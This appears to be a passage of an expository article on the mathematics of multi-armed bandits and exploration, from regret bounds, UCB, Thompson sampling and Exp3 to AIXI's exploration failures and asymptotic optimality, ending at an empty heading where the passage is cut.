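# Lattimore and Szepesvári's Bandit Algorithms: the mathematics of exploration and its use in AI safety

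## The exploration problem and the book that sets it out

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and sees the reward from that option, but not the rewards the others would have given. Statisticians have studied these problems since 1933, and large technology companies now use bandit algorithms to place adverts, set prices and recommend news. The theory is also relevant to AI safety, because a system that learns by acting has to try some actions before it knows their effects. *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, is a standard text on the subject.

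Lattimore and Szepesvári introduce the problem with a slot machine that has two levers. A player has pulled each lever five times. The left lever paid $0, $10, $0, $0 and $10, an average of $4. The right lever paid $10 and then $0 four times, an average of $2. The player has ten pulls left and must decide whether to use them all on the left lever.

Exploiting means pulling the lever that looks best so far. On the record above, that is the left lever, and ten more pulls of it should bring in about $40. But the record is short, and the two levers differ by only one $10 payoff. Suppose the right lever really pays $10 half the time, for a true average of $5. It would still pay out at most once in five pulls about 19% of the time. A player who then stayed on the left would never discover the mistake, because only pulls of the right lever give information about it.

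Exploring means pulling the worse-looking lever in order to learn about it. If the left lever's true average is $4 and the right lever's is $2, each further test of the right lever costs $2 on average. Whether a test is worth that much depends on how many pulls remain in which to use the answer, and on the last pull the information has no value because no pulls remain.

### The model and its measure of success

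In bandit terminology, the player is the learner, the levers are arms, and the number of rounds, n, is the horizon. In each round t, the learner chooses an arm, Aₜ, and then receives a reward, Xₜ. A policy is a rule for choosing the next arm, perhaps with some randomness, based on past choices and rewards. The learner knows only that its environment belongs to some set, the environment class. One such class, the Bernoulli bandits, contains every k-armed machine in which each arm a gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability μₐ and 0 otherwise.

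Regret is the expected total reward of a benchmark policy over n rounds, minus the expected total reward of the learner over the same rounds. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution, and the natural benchmark is to play the arm with the highest mean, μ*, every time. The regret is then

Rₙ = nμ* − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ],

where the expectation E averages over the luck of the rewards and over any randomness in the policy.

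The same quantity has a second form, which Lattimore and Szepesvári call the main result of their chapter on the stochastic model. Let the gap of arm a be Δₐ = μ* − μₐ, the amount by which its mean falls short of the best, and let Tₐ(n) be the number of times the learner plays arm a in n rounds. Lecture notes from IIT Madras, *Regret minimization in K-armed bandits*, give the formula as a lemma:

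Rₙ = Σₐ Δₐ E[Tₐ(n)].

The proof is mostly routine. Each pull of arm a loses Δₐ on average, and a pull of the best arm loses nothing. Adding up these losses over all rounds and grouping them by arm gives the sum.

If three arms pay $1 with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, their gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A learner that plays them 850, 110 and 40 times in expectation over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 0.1 × 110 + 0.4 × 40, or $27. The first formula gives the same result, since the best arm would have earned $700 in expectation and the learner earns $673. The 40 pulls of the worst arm cost more than the 110 pulls of the middle one ($16 against $11). To control regret, a designer has to control how often the learner plays each inferior arm, but can allow more plays of arms that are nearly as good as the best.

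A learner that always picks among these three arms at random loses about 17 cents a round. Its regret is $167 after 1,000 rounds and $1,667 after 10,000. Regret that grows in proportion to the horizon n, as it does here, shows that a learner keeps making the same mistake. Trying each arm five times and then staying with the leader does better on average, but its regret also grows in proportion to n, because there is a fixed chance that the wrong arm is ahead when the trial ends and the learner then plays that arm in every later round.

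Sublinear regret means that Rₙ/n, the average loss per round, tends to zero as n grows. By the decomposition, this can happen only if the share of pulls going to each arm with a positive gap also tends to zero, and in that sense the learner has learned which arm to play. If regret grew like √n dollars, the average loss would be about 3 cents a round over 1,000 rounds and 1 cent over 10,000. Growth of order √n is the best possible guarantee over all Bernoulli bandits, up to a constant factor.

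Lattimore and Szepesvári describe sublinear regret as a relatively weak objective. It doesn't specify how large the loss is at any particular horizon. Regret is also an expectation, so it can hide differences in risk. They illustrate this with two learners whose total rewards follow different distributions. One has the higher average but also a reasonable chance of receiving less than the other's lowest possible reward. Someone who cares about bad outcomes might sensibly prefer the other learner, even though its regret is higher.

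### Why the environment class matters

For any single machine, the policy that plays the best arm from the start has zero regret. Always pulling the left lever, for example, gives zero regret on every machine where the left lever is best, but on all the others its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A regret guarantee is therefore informative only when it holds across a class of environments, and how strong it can be depends on how large the class is.

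Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of two arms, left and right, that yield a reward with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, where θ is unknown. Pulling either arm gives information about both, so the learner could learn about the right arm by pulling only the left. In the larger class where the two probabilities vary independently, pulling the left arm gives no information about the right, so the learner has to pull each arm to learn about it.

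Worst-case regret is the maximum regret over a class of environments, so adding environments to the class can raise it but never lower it. A guarantee that covers more environments may therefore be weaker for each of them, but it can't be stronger. A rich enough class can represent almost anything, but Lattimore and Szepesvári write that "with too much generality it becomes impossible to say much."

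### Stochastic, adversarial and Bayesian bandits

The stochastic model assumes that the arms do not change. This is false in many applications, because news stories go stale and customers change their habits. One response is the adversarial bandit model, which assumes almost nothing about the rewards. They may form any sequence, provided that they stay within fixed bounds and that the environment sets them without access to the learner's actions.

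With so little assumed about the rewards, the benchmark has to be more modest. Suppose there are two arms and 1,000 rounds, and before play begins someone tosses a coin for each round to decide which arm will pay $1 and which will pay nothing. The best sequence of choices in hindsight earns $1,000, but no learner can expect more than $500, because earlier rounds don't help predict later ones. Regret against the best sequence would average $500 for every policy, good or bad, and would grow linearly with the number of rounds. Always playing whichever arm turns out better overall earns only about $513 on average, and a learner can hope to stay close to that.

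This is why the theory usually compares the adversarial learner with fixed arms alone. Lattimore and Szepesvári observe that this moves the assumption of stationarity from the environment into the definition of regret. Low regret therefore may not mean that the learner did well. If the left arm gives a reward only in odd rounds and the right arm only in even rounds, each fixed arm earns half of the available reward. A learner that also earns half has zero regret, although alternating between the arms would have earned all of it.

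The Bayesian formulation keeps the environment class and adds a prior, a probability distribution over its members. A policy's regret differs between environments, so the Bayesian objective is its average regret, weighted by the prior. The best policy is the one that minimizes this average, which defines "best" without reference to the worst case. Which policy is best therefore depends on the prior, and a policy with low average regret can still do badly in an environment to which the prior gives little weight.

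### From Thompson's trials to the book

The first paper on bandits was a medical one, published by William R. Thompson in *Biometrika* in 1933. It was prompted by the cruelty of running a drug trial blindly, without changing who gets which treatment as the evidence comes in. Thompson sampling is named after him. The word "bandit" dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how animals learn. They put mice in a T-shaped maze with food at one end or the other, and for their human subjects they commissioned a machine with two arms and random pay-offs. It became known as the two-armed bandit because "one-armed bandit" was an old name for a slot machine.

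Lattimore and Szepesvári give the mathematician Herbert Robbins much of the credit for popularising the field, beginning with a paper in 1952. The statistician Tze Lai, in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Bandit Algorithms*, dates multi-armed bandits from that paper. Lai says that his 1985 paper with Robbins advanced the theory through the concept of regret and a sharp lower bound on how slowly regret can grow. Web companies had widely adopted bandit algorithms by the time the book went to press, but Lattimore and Szepesvári could not name a clinical trial that had used one.

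Lattimore worked on very general agents before he turned to bandits. By his own account, he took his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, an idealised agent that treats every computable environment as possible, and the two studied what such general agents can achieve. He is now a research scientist at DeepMind in London. His home page lists a second book, *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, in 2026, and a move that year to the team working on provenance and SynthID, DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated content. Szepesvári is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and leads DeepMind's Foundations team, according to *Csaba Szepesvári*, an undated profile from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). His University of Alberta biography, *Csaba Szepesvari*, lists him as co-inventor of UCT, a search algorithm that runs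 a bandit algorithm at each node of a game tree. A variant of UCT was part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Lattimore and Szepesvári put a free draft of the book online well before publication. The July 2018 draft has 37 chapters, and the printed book has 38 because the chapter on Bayesian methods became two. A free online edition is still available, with the same content as the print edition except for corrected typos and different page numbers.

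Lattimore and Szepesvári divide the book into eight parts. Part I sets out the model and the probability theory it needs. Parts II and III give algorithms for a finite number of arms, first stochastic and then adversarial, and Part IV proves lower bounds, which are limits that no algorithm can beat. Part V adds side information about each round (contextual bandits) and arms whose mean rewards follow a linear formula. Part VI returns to the linear case with adversarial rewards. Part VII collects other topics, among them ranking, changing environments, Bayesian methods and "pure exploration", where only the quality of the learner's final choice counts. Part VIII, "Beyond Bandits", has two chapters that each relax assumptions made throughout the rest of the book.

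A shorter textbook by Slivkins (2019) fills some of the gaps in *Bandit Algorithms*. It has a chapter on "bandits with knapsacks", where pulls also use up a limited budget, and another on bandits and agents. Neither book has a chapter on AI safety.

### The limits the authors state

Lattimore and Szepesvári name three restrictions in their first chapter. One is that the learner observes its reward in every round. Their discussion of advertising suggests how easily this assumption could fail. A website's owners can measure clicks but may care about user satisfaction or fairness, and a bandit algorithm that receives clicks as its reward will maximise clicks. Chapter 37 covers partial monitoring, where the learner does not observe the reward directly and has to infer what it can from other signals.

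*Bandit Algorithms* also leaves out other strategic agents. If a shop adjusts its prices with a bandit algorithm, customers may notice and hold off buying to bring the price down. Their behaviour then depends on what they expect the algorithm to do. Lattimore and Szepesvári leave this to game theory, which they think would need a book of its own.

The remaining restriction is that the learner never has to plan, because its choice today has no effect on the arms or rewards available tomorrow. In the slot-machine example, the player loses only the gap on a bad pull, and both levers are unchanged in the next round. Thompson's medical trial fits the assumption if each round is a new patient, because a poor treatment harms the person who receives it but leaves the next patient's options intact. It would not fit a series of treatments given to one patient, where an early mistake can rule out a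 later cure. Problems of that second kind belong to reinforcement learning, which the book covers only in its final chapter.

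## Choosing among slot machines: how much exploration is needed

It can take many pulls to tell a good arm from a worse one. In a small example, a machine has two arms whose rewards follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with variance 1. The left arm has mean 0 and the right arm has mean −0.5, so the gap Δ is 0.5, and the horizon n is 1,000. Always playing the right arm, which is the worse one, would give a regret of 500, and tossing a coin each round would give 250. The noise in a single reward is typically about twice the size of the gap, so a handful of pulls reveals little about which arm is better.

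### Explore-then-commit

An explore-then-commit policy plays each arm m times and then stays with the arm that has the higher average. Its regret has two parts. Exploration includes m pulls of the worse arm, which cost mΔ. After that, the learner loses Δ in each of the remaining n − 2m rounds if it has committed to the wrong arm. This happens only if noise in the two averages outweighs the gap. The difference between two averages of m pulls has variance 2/m, and a standard bound on Gaussian tails puts the chance of such an error at no more than exp(−mΔ²/4). So

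Rₙ ≤ mΔ + (n − 2m)Δ exp(−mΔ²/4).

More exploration raises the first term and shrinks the second exponentially. Replacing n − 2m by n and minimising over m gives m = (4/Δ²) log(nΔ²/4), with natural logarithms throughout. In the example, m is 66.2, which rounds up to 67 pulls of each arm. Exploration then adds 33.5 to the regret, and the risk of a wrong commitment adds at most 7.6. A closed formula that allows for the rounding, Δ + (4/Δ)(1 + log(nΔ²/4)), bounds the regret at just under 42. The tail bound is conservative, and an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives a best m of about 38 and a regret of about 26.

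The formula for m depends on the gap Δ, which the learner does not know. If the gap were 2, then 67 pulls of the worse arm would add 134 to the regret, although seven pulls of each arm would have been enough to keep regret below about 16. If the gap were 0.1, the learner would still commit to the wrong arm about 28% of the time after 67 pulls of each. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that a designer who sets m from the horizon alone can guarantee regret of order n^(2/3), which is worse than the order √n that other policies achieve. Using the data to decide when to stop exploring removes most of this disadvantage.

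### Optimism: the UCB algorithm

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm never commits. It gives each arm an optimistic score, or index, and plays the arm with the highest one:

UCBₐ = μ̂ₐ + √(2 log(1/δ) / Tₐ).

Here μ̂ₐ is the arm's average reward so far, Tₐ is the number of times the learner has played it, and δ is a small error probability. With δ = 1/n², the bonus in the example is 5.3 after one pull and 0.53 after a hundred. An arm can therefore have a high index because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely played it.

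The proof that this works starts from the confidence intervals. For a fixed number of pulls, the chance that an arm's average falls short of its true mean by more than the bonus is at most δ. There are at most n possible pull counts, so the chance that the best arm's index ever drops below its true mean μ* is at most nδ = 1/n. The chance that a given worse arm's average ever exceeds its true mean by more than its bonus is also at most 1/n.

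Suppose neither error occurs. The best arm's index is then always at least μ*, while a worse arm's index is at most its true mean plus twice its bonus. The learner can play the worse arm only while twice the bonus is at least the gap. With δ = 1/n² the bonus is √(4 log n / Tₐ), so this stops being possible after 16 log n / Δₐ² pulls. If an error does occur, the learner might waste all n rounds, but the probability of that is at most 2/n, which adds no more than two pulls in expectation. With one more for rounding, a worse arm receives at most 3 + 16 log n / Δₐ² pulls on average. Multiplying by the gap and summing over the inferior arms gives

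Rₙ ≤ Σₐ (3Δₐ + 16 log n / Δₐ).

The algorithm achieves this without knowing any of the gaps. But in the example the bound is about 223, hardly better than the 250 from choosing arms by coin toss. Much of that figure comes from loose steps in the proof. If both arms' observed averages equalled their true means, the two indices would balance after about 61 pulls of the right arm, for a regret of about 31. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) describes a significant gap between the classical bounds and the regret that UCB actually incurs, and develops a more precise analysis to close it.

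The bound also grows without limit as a gap approaches zero, even though playing a nearly optimal arm costs almost nothing. A worst-case version avoids this by splitting the arms at some threshold gap. Arms below the threshold cost at most n times the threshold in total, and the earlier bound covers the others. Choosing the threshold to balance the two costs gives

Rₙ ≤ 8√(nk log n) + 3 Σₐ Δₐ,

where k is the number of arms. On the example this is 942, more than the 500 that even the worst policy could lose. The value of the result is in its rate, which holds for every combination of gaps.

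Smaller bonuses improve both results. One version of UCB has regret that approaches 2 log n / Δ per inferior arm for large n. Another, called MOSS, removes the √log n from the worst-case bound. But MOSS can do much worse than ordinary UCB on some machines. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe one with k arms and a horizon of k³, where UCB's regret is of order k log k and MOSS's is of order k².

They also warn that lowering expected regret can make rare outcomes worse. For a carefully tuned policy with two arms, expected regret is roughly nΔδ + (1/Δ) log(1/δ), where δ is now the chance of settling on the wrong arm. Expected regret is lowest when δ is about 1/(nΔ²), or 1 in 250 in the example, but each such mistake adds close to 500 to the regret. Setting δ to 1/(nΔ)², or 1 in 250,000, roughly doubles the approximate expected regret but makes the large loss a thousand times rarer.

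Computers have checked several of these upper bounds. Degenne and Rauber's *Bandit algorithms in Lean* proves regret bounds for explore-then-commit and UCB in Lean, a language whose software verifies each step of a proof. The UCB theorem in Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* has a constant c that scales the bonus. With c = 2 and unit-variance noise, its leading term is the 16 log n / Δ above with n + 1 in place of n. Faber's *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) uses a different proof assistant and gives weaker assurance, because a central theorem on expected pull counts assumes an inequality that is almost its conclusion. A materials-science paper, *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026), includes a Lean proof for an optimistic algorithm with linear rewards, but the proof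 takes 12 standard facts about matrices as axioms.

### Why no learner can do much better

The usual proof of a lower bound compares two environments that produce similar data but have different best actions. Environment A is the running example, and B is the same except that the right arm has mean +0.5. Only pulls of the right arm help to tell A from B. If the learner makes few of them in A, it will often behave the same way in B, where it should be playing the right arm.

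Relative entropy measures how well data can separate two hypotheses. For unit-variance Gaussian rewards, each pull of an arm whose mean differs by d between the environments adds d²/2 to it. Here d = 1, so the total is E[T]/2, where E[T] is the expected number of pulls of the right arm in A. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) uses the standard inequality that, for any event, the probability that it happens in A plus the probability that it does not happen in B is at least ½ exp(−relative entropy).

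Take the event that the learner plays the left arm at most 500 times. If this happens in A, the learner loses at least 250. If it does not happen in B, the learner also loses at least 250. Therefore

R(A) + R(B) ≥ 125 exp(−E[T]/2).

A learner that plays the right arm only twice on average in A has a combined regret of at least 46, and so at least 23 in one of the two environments. Each additional pull lowers this bound by a constant factor. To keep both regrets small as the horizon grows, the number of pulls must therefore grow like log n.

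The sharpest result comes from making the right arm in B only slightly better than the left. The means then differ by little more than Δ, each pull contributes about Δ²/2, and the learner needs about 2 log n / Δ² pulls of the right arm in A. Multiplying by the gap gives the bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985, stated here for unit-variance Gaussian arms:

lim inf Rₙ / log n ≥ Σₐ 2/Δₐ, summing over the inferior arms.

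The bound applies only to consistent policies, meaning those whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n in every environment in the class. Without that condition it would be false, since always playing the left arm has zero regret in A. The refined version of UCB meets the bound exactly in the limit. In the example, 2 log n / Δ is 27.6, slightly more than the 26 that explore-then-commit achieves when tuned with the true gap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the limit of large n and a policy tuned to one gap need not be consistent.

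For a fixed horizon, the hardest gap is one that is too small to detect. If two arms differed by 0.016, 500 pulls of each would estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.063, four times the gap. A learner could do little better than guess, and would lose about 8 in total reward. With k arms, some arm receives no more than about n/k pulls, so the learner can fail to notice that this arm is better by about √(k/n). Missing that advantage for n rounds loses about √(kn) in reward.

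That is the worst-case lower bound, up to a constant. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) derives an explicit version from an exercise in *Bandit Algorithms*. For unit-variance Gaussian arms with means between −0.5 and 0.5, every policy has regret of at least √(kn)/8 for some choice of means. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 5.6. MOSS reaches the same order, so the best achievable worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(kn).

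Recent work improves the worst-case regret bound for narrower classes of problems. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) finds that if A of the k arms are optimal, worst-case regret is of order √n × (k − A)/√(kA), up to logarithmic factors. With 100 arms, the multiplier of √n falls from 9.9 when one arm is optimal to 0.7 when 50 are.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by randomising according to the learner's uncertainty. The learner keeps a posterior, its probability distribution over environments given the data so far. In each round it draws one hypothesis from the posterior and plays the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the version for arms that pay 0 or 1. For each arm, the learner draws a value from the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, where S and F are the arm's numbers of successes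 and failures so far. It then plays the arm with the highest value.

In the running example with a very flat prior, the learner draws a value for each arm from a Gaussian centred on the arm's observed average reward, with variance 1 divided by its number of pulls. If the observed averages equal the true means, the learner picks the worse arm 13% of the time after ten pulls of each arm, and 1.3% of the time after forty. Exploration decreases as evidence accumulates, without anyone setting a stopping time or a bonus.

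The Bayesian guarantee concerns regret averaged over the learner's prior, and it assumes that the environment is drawn from that prior. Given the data so far, the arm the learner plays and the best arm have the same probability distribution, because both come from the posterior. Their upper confidence bounds are therefore equal on average, so the learner's expected loss in a round is roughly the width of the confidence interval for the arm it plays. An arm's interval narrows with each pull, and adding up the widths over all rounds gives a Bayesian regret of order √(kn log n).

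A frequentist guarantee drops that assumption and holds for each environment in the class separately. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives a bound of the same order, √(kn log n), for Thompson sampling with Beta priors. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) surveys earlier results, including a Gaussian version with log k in place of log n. Thompson sampling also attains the Lai–Robbins rate for arms that pay 0 or 1, which Lattimore and Szepesvári credit to Emilie Kaufmann and colleagues.

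Two papers from 2026 examine how the prior and the added randomness affect regret. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* shows that a more spread-out prior adds only to the regret from initial exploration and does not multiply the term that grows with √n. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* studies a setting where the number of unknown parameters grows in proportion to the horizon. There, Thompson sampling's total regret is between one and two times that of a greedy rule that acts on the posterior mean, so the extra randomness increases regret overall.

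### Exp3 and adversarial rewards

UCB is deterministic, apart from how it breaks ties, so an adversary who knows its code can predict every move. With two arms, the adversary can give the chosen arm a reward of 0 each round and the other arm a reward of 1. After 1,000 rounds the learner has earned nothing, while playing the better arm every round would have earned at least 500. The same construction works against any deterministic policy.

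Exp3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") therefore chooses arms at random, giving higher probability to those that have done well. It estimates how well each arm has done from the rewards it has observed, and it observes more rewards from the arms it plays most. Importance weighting corrects for this imbalance. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and define loss as 1 minus reward. When the learner plays an arm that it had probability p of choosing, it records that arm's loss divided by p, and it records zero for every other arm. If p = 0.2 and the loss is 1, the estimate is 5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 1.

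Each arm's probability is then proportional to exp(−η × its total estimated loss), where η is a learning rate. The proof bounds regret by (log k)/η + ηnk/2. A small η makes the learner slow to favour the better arm, and a large η makes it overreact to noisy estimates. The best choice balances the two terms and gives

Rₙ ≤ √(2nk log k).

For two arms and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.026 and the bound is 53. The bound holds for every reward sequence fixed in advance, yet it exceeds the best possible order, √(kn), by only a factor of √(log k). More elaborate algorithms remove that factor.

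The guarantee again holds only on average. Because Exp3 divides by p, its estimates are very noisy for arms it rarely plays. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that for typical learning rates and long horizons, there are reward sequences on which Exp3 has more than a 1 in 131 chance of losing at least n/4 relative to the best arm. The average loss stays small because other runs beat the best fixed arm. A variant called Exp3-IX adds a small constant to p before dividing, which biases the estimates slightly but gives a regret bound that holds with high probability.

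Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, determine the optimal regret for a related problem in which N experts each recommend an arm every round and the learner competes with the best expert. It is of order √(nk log(N/k)). *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a single algorithm that adapts to whether rewards are stochastic or adversarial and has smaller regret when the best arm's total loss is small.

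Randomisation cannot help if early actions change what is available later. Suppose one environment pays 1 in every round if the learner's first action was left and 0 otherwise, and another does so only if the first action was right. The learner can't tell which environment it is in until after its first action, when it is too late to change it. So whatever the learner does, its expected loss compared with the better first action grows in proportion to n in at least one of the environments.

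### When a bad arm is worth playing

So far, pulling an arm has given information only about that arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári's main objection to optimism comes from linear bandits, where pulling one arm can also give information about others. Each arm is a list of numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. The book's example, under the heading "Clouds Looming for Optimism", first appeared in their 2016 paper. One version has the three arms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.99, 0.02). If the true weights are (1, 0), the mean rewards are 1, 0 and 0.99.

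The learner soon discovers that (0, 1) is a bad arm, but deciding between the other two is harder. Since the first weight is 1, the arm (0.99, 0.02) is better than (1, 0) only if the second weight exceeds 0.5. Pulling the bad arm measures the second weight directly. About 8 log n pulls are enough to rule out 0.5, by the same calculation as for Lai and Robbins, and each pull adds 1 to the regret. Without the bad arm, the learner would have to compare two arms whose means differ by 0.01. That takes about 20,000 log n pulls, each adding 0.01, for a regret of 200 log n. Over a million rounds, the regret is roughly 110 with the bad arm and 2,760 without it.

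An optimistic learner plays the bad arm only while it might be the best one. It stops once its confidence bounds put the second weight below 1, even if they still allow 0.5. For any standard optimistic algorithm, whatever the constant in its confidence bounds, Lattimore and Szepesvári can adjust the third arm so that these plays give too little information. The learner then has to gather the rest from the nearly optimal arm, and its long-run regret can be arbitrarily many times the best achievable. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, because the bad arm soon stops ranking first in its draws.

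The objection concerns long horizons. Over 1,000 rounds, playing an arm with a gap of 0.01 loses at most 10 in expected reward, so a learner need not explore enough to rule it out. Both methods also remain close to optimal in the worst case. Still, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports that in simulations on this family of three arms, standard optimistic and Thompson-sampling algorithms did much worse than methods that take the value of information into account.

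Lattimore and Szepesvári give an algorithm that does achieve the best long-run rate. It makes rough estimates, calculates how often to play each arm to get the necessary information with the least regret, and falls back on UCB if later data contradict the estimates. They call it "extraordinarily naive" and leave a practical version to later work. In the book they conclude that optimism suits problems where every action reveals its own value and nothing about the others. When taking an action may not reveal its value, an optimistic learner may not achieve even sublinear regret.

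## AIXI: exploring when the environment could be anything

The last chapter of *Bandit Algorithms*, *Markov Decision Processes*, drops the assumption that pulling an arm leaves every arm unchanged. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, and the learner's action affects both its reward and the next state. A mistake can then reduce reward for more than one round, because the learner may need many steps to get back to a good state.

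The diameter D measures how long that can take. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose regret after T steps is of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, in any MDP with S states and A actions per state. They also prove a lower bound of order √(DSAT) for every learner. With ten states, two actions and a million steps, the upper bound is about 14,000 × D, even without its constants and logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed a million, so the bound is uninformative once D passes about 70.

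A trap makes D infinite because no policy leads out of it, so the bound is infinite at every horizon. A better algorithm would not help, because every learner has regret proportional to the horizon in at least one environment with a trap, as in the earlier example where the first action decided every later reward.

### Why AIXI can stop exploring

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, may face any environment in which a computer program could generate the next observation and reward from the history so far. Some of these environments never return to an earlier state, and some contain traps, where the agent can't undo a mistake.

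AIXI starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each computable environment ν. A common choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted average of all these environments is the mixture

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν.

AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a geometric discount factor γ of 0.9, each step counts 10% less than the one before, so the next 29 steps carry about 95% of the total weight. Such a span is called the agent's effective horizon. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from the current step on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

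*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the exploration trade-off "automatically, or rather, implicitly". This is true on average over the prior, because AIXI tests an action whenever it expects, under ξ, that the information will gain more reward than the test gives up. But AIXI may never learn to act well in its actual environment.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with discount factor γ = 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the risky action never giving 1, and probability ¼ to it giving 1 from the start. Trying the risky action once at the start has a value of at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from always taking the safe action.

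Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is now 1/103, and another test is worth at most 0.455. The agent never tests again, because safe actions bring no new evidence. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent keeps getting half the reward it could. By the same calculation, any failed test from step 9 onwards ends exploration.

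Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Orseau showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be optimal in this sense, because such an agent eventually stops exploring in some environments.

A bad prior can stop exploration from the first step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, choose any computable policy π and construct an environment that behaves like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They build a new prior that gives this environment weight ½ and the original mixture weight ε/2. While the agent follows π, both make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, the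 agent remains 99% sure that deviating would end all reward. It will follow π as long as it expects π to yield more than 1% of the maximum reward.

Leike and Hutter designed this prior to make AIXI fail, and a more natural one might do better. But the prior is still legitimate for AIXI, with positive weight on every computable environment, and there is no agreed test for which priors are natural. The agent could learn that the danger isn't real only by deviating, and the prior makes deviating seem too dangerous to try.

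### Two standards of eventual optimality

Lattimore and Hutter ask whether any agent could do better. Let V*(h) be the best value achievable in the true environment after history h, and let Vπ(h) be the value of the agent's own policy π from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

V*(h) − Vπ(h) → 0

as the history that π generates grows longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.

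Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for every computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. In their model, a policy is a fixed function from histories to actions, so it uses no randomness. The proof uses two actions, up and down, and is easiest to follow with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

In environment μ, up always gives a reward of ½ and down always gives a reward of 0. The best policy plays up forever and has value ½. Suppose π is strongly asymptotically optimal, so its value in μ must converge to ½. Whenever π starts a run of three downs, its value at that point is at most 0.36. If this happened infinitely often, its value would not converge to ½. So there is a step T after which π never plays down three times in a row.

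Environment ν is identical to μ until T. After T, up still gives a reward of ½ and down still gives 0, except that the third down in a row gives 1, as does every down after that. Since π never plays three downs in a row after T, it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ and behaves the same way. Its value is never more than ½ after T. A policy that always plays down would receive 0 twice and then 1 forever, for a value of 0.81. The gap never falls below 0.31, so π is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all. For other discount functions, the run of downs must be long enough to account for a quarter of the discount weight.

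The bandit lower bound also compares two environments, but there the arms are fixed, so each pull of the worse arm adds evidence and about log n pulls are enough. Here, the environments differ only after T, which depends on when the policy stops exploring, so no number of earlier tests can distinguish them. To be strongly optimal in μ, a deterministic agent has to stop making long tests, and then it can't detect that the environment has changed.

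No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because a computable environment can run the policy's program and defeat it, just as the adversary defeats UCB by predicting its moves. For some discount functions, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not. With weights γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), for example, half of the remaining weight at step t falls on rewards after about step 2t. A test that matters may then have to last from step t to step 2t, and an agent that keeps making such tests loses too much reward on average to be weakly optimal.

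With geometric discounting, the horizon stays fixed and weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At each step k, it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log k steps. Over a million steps, the agent averages about 14 bursts and 95 random actions, which is less than 0.01% of its actions. New bursts keep occurring and eventually outlast any fixed horizon, so the agent is certain to discover any error that continues to matter. The agent is not computable, because no program can always find the first consistent environment.

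### Agents that keep exploring

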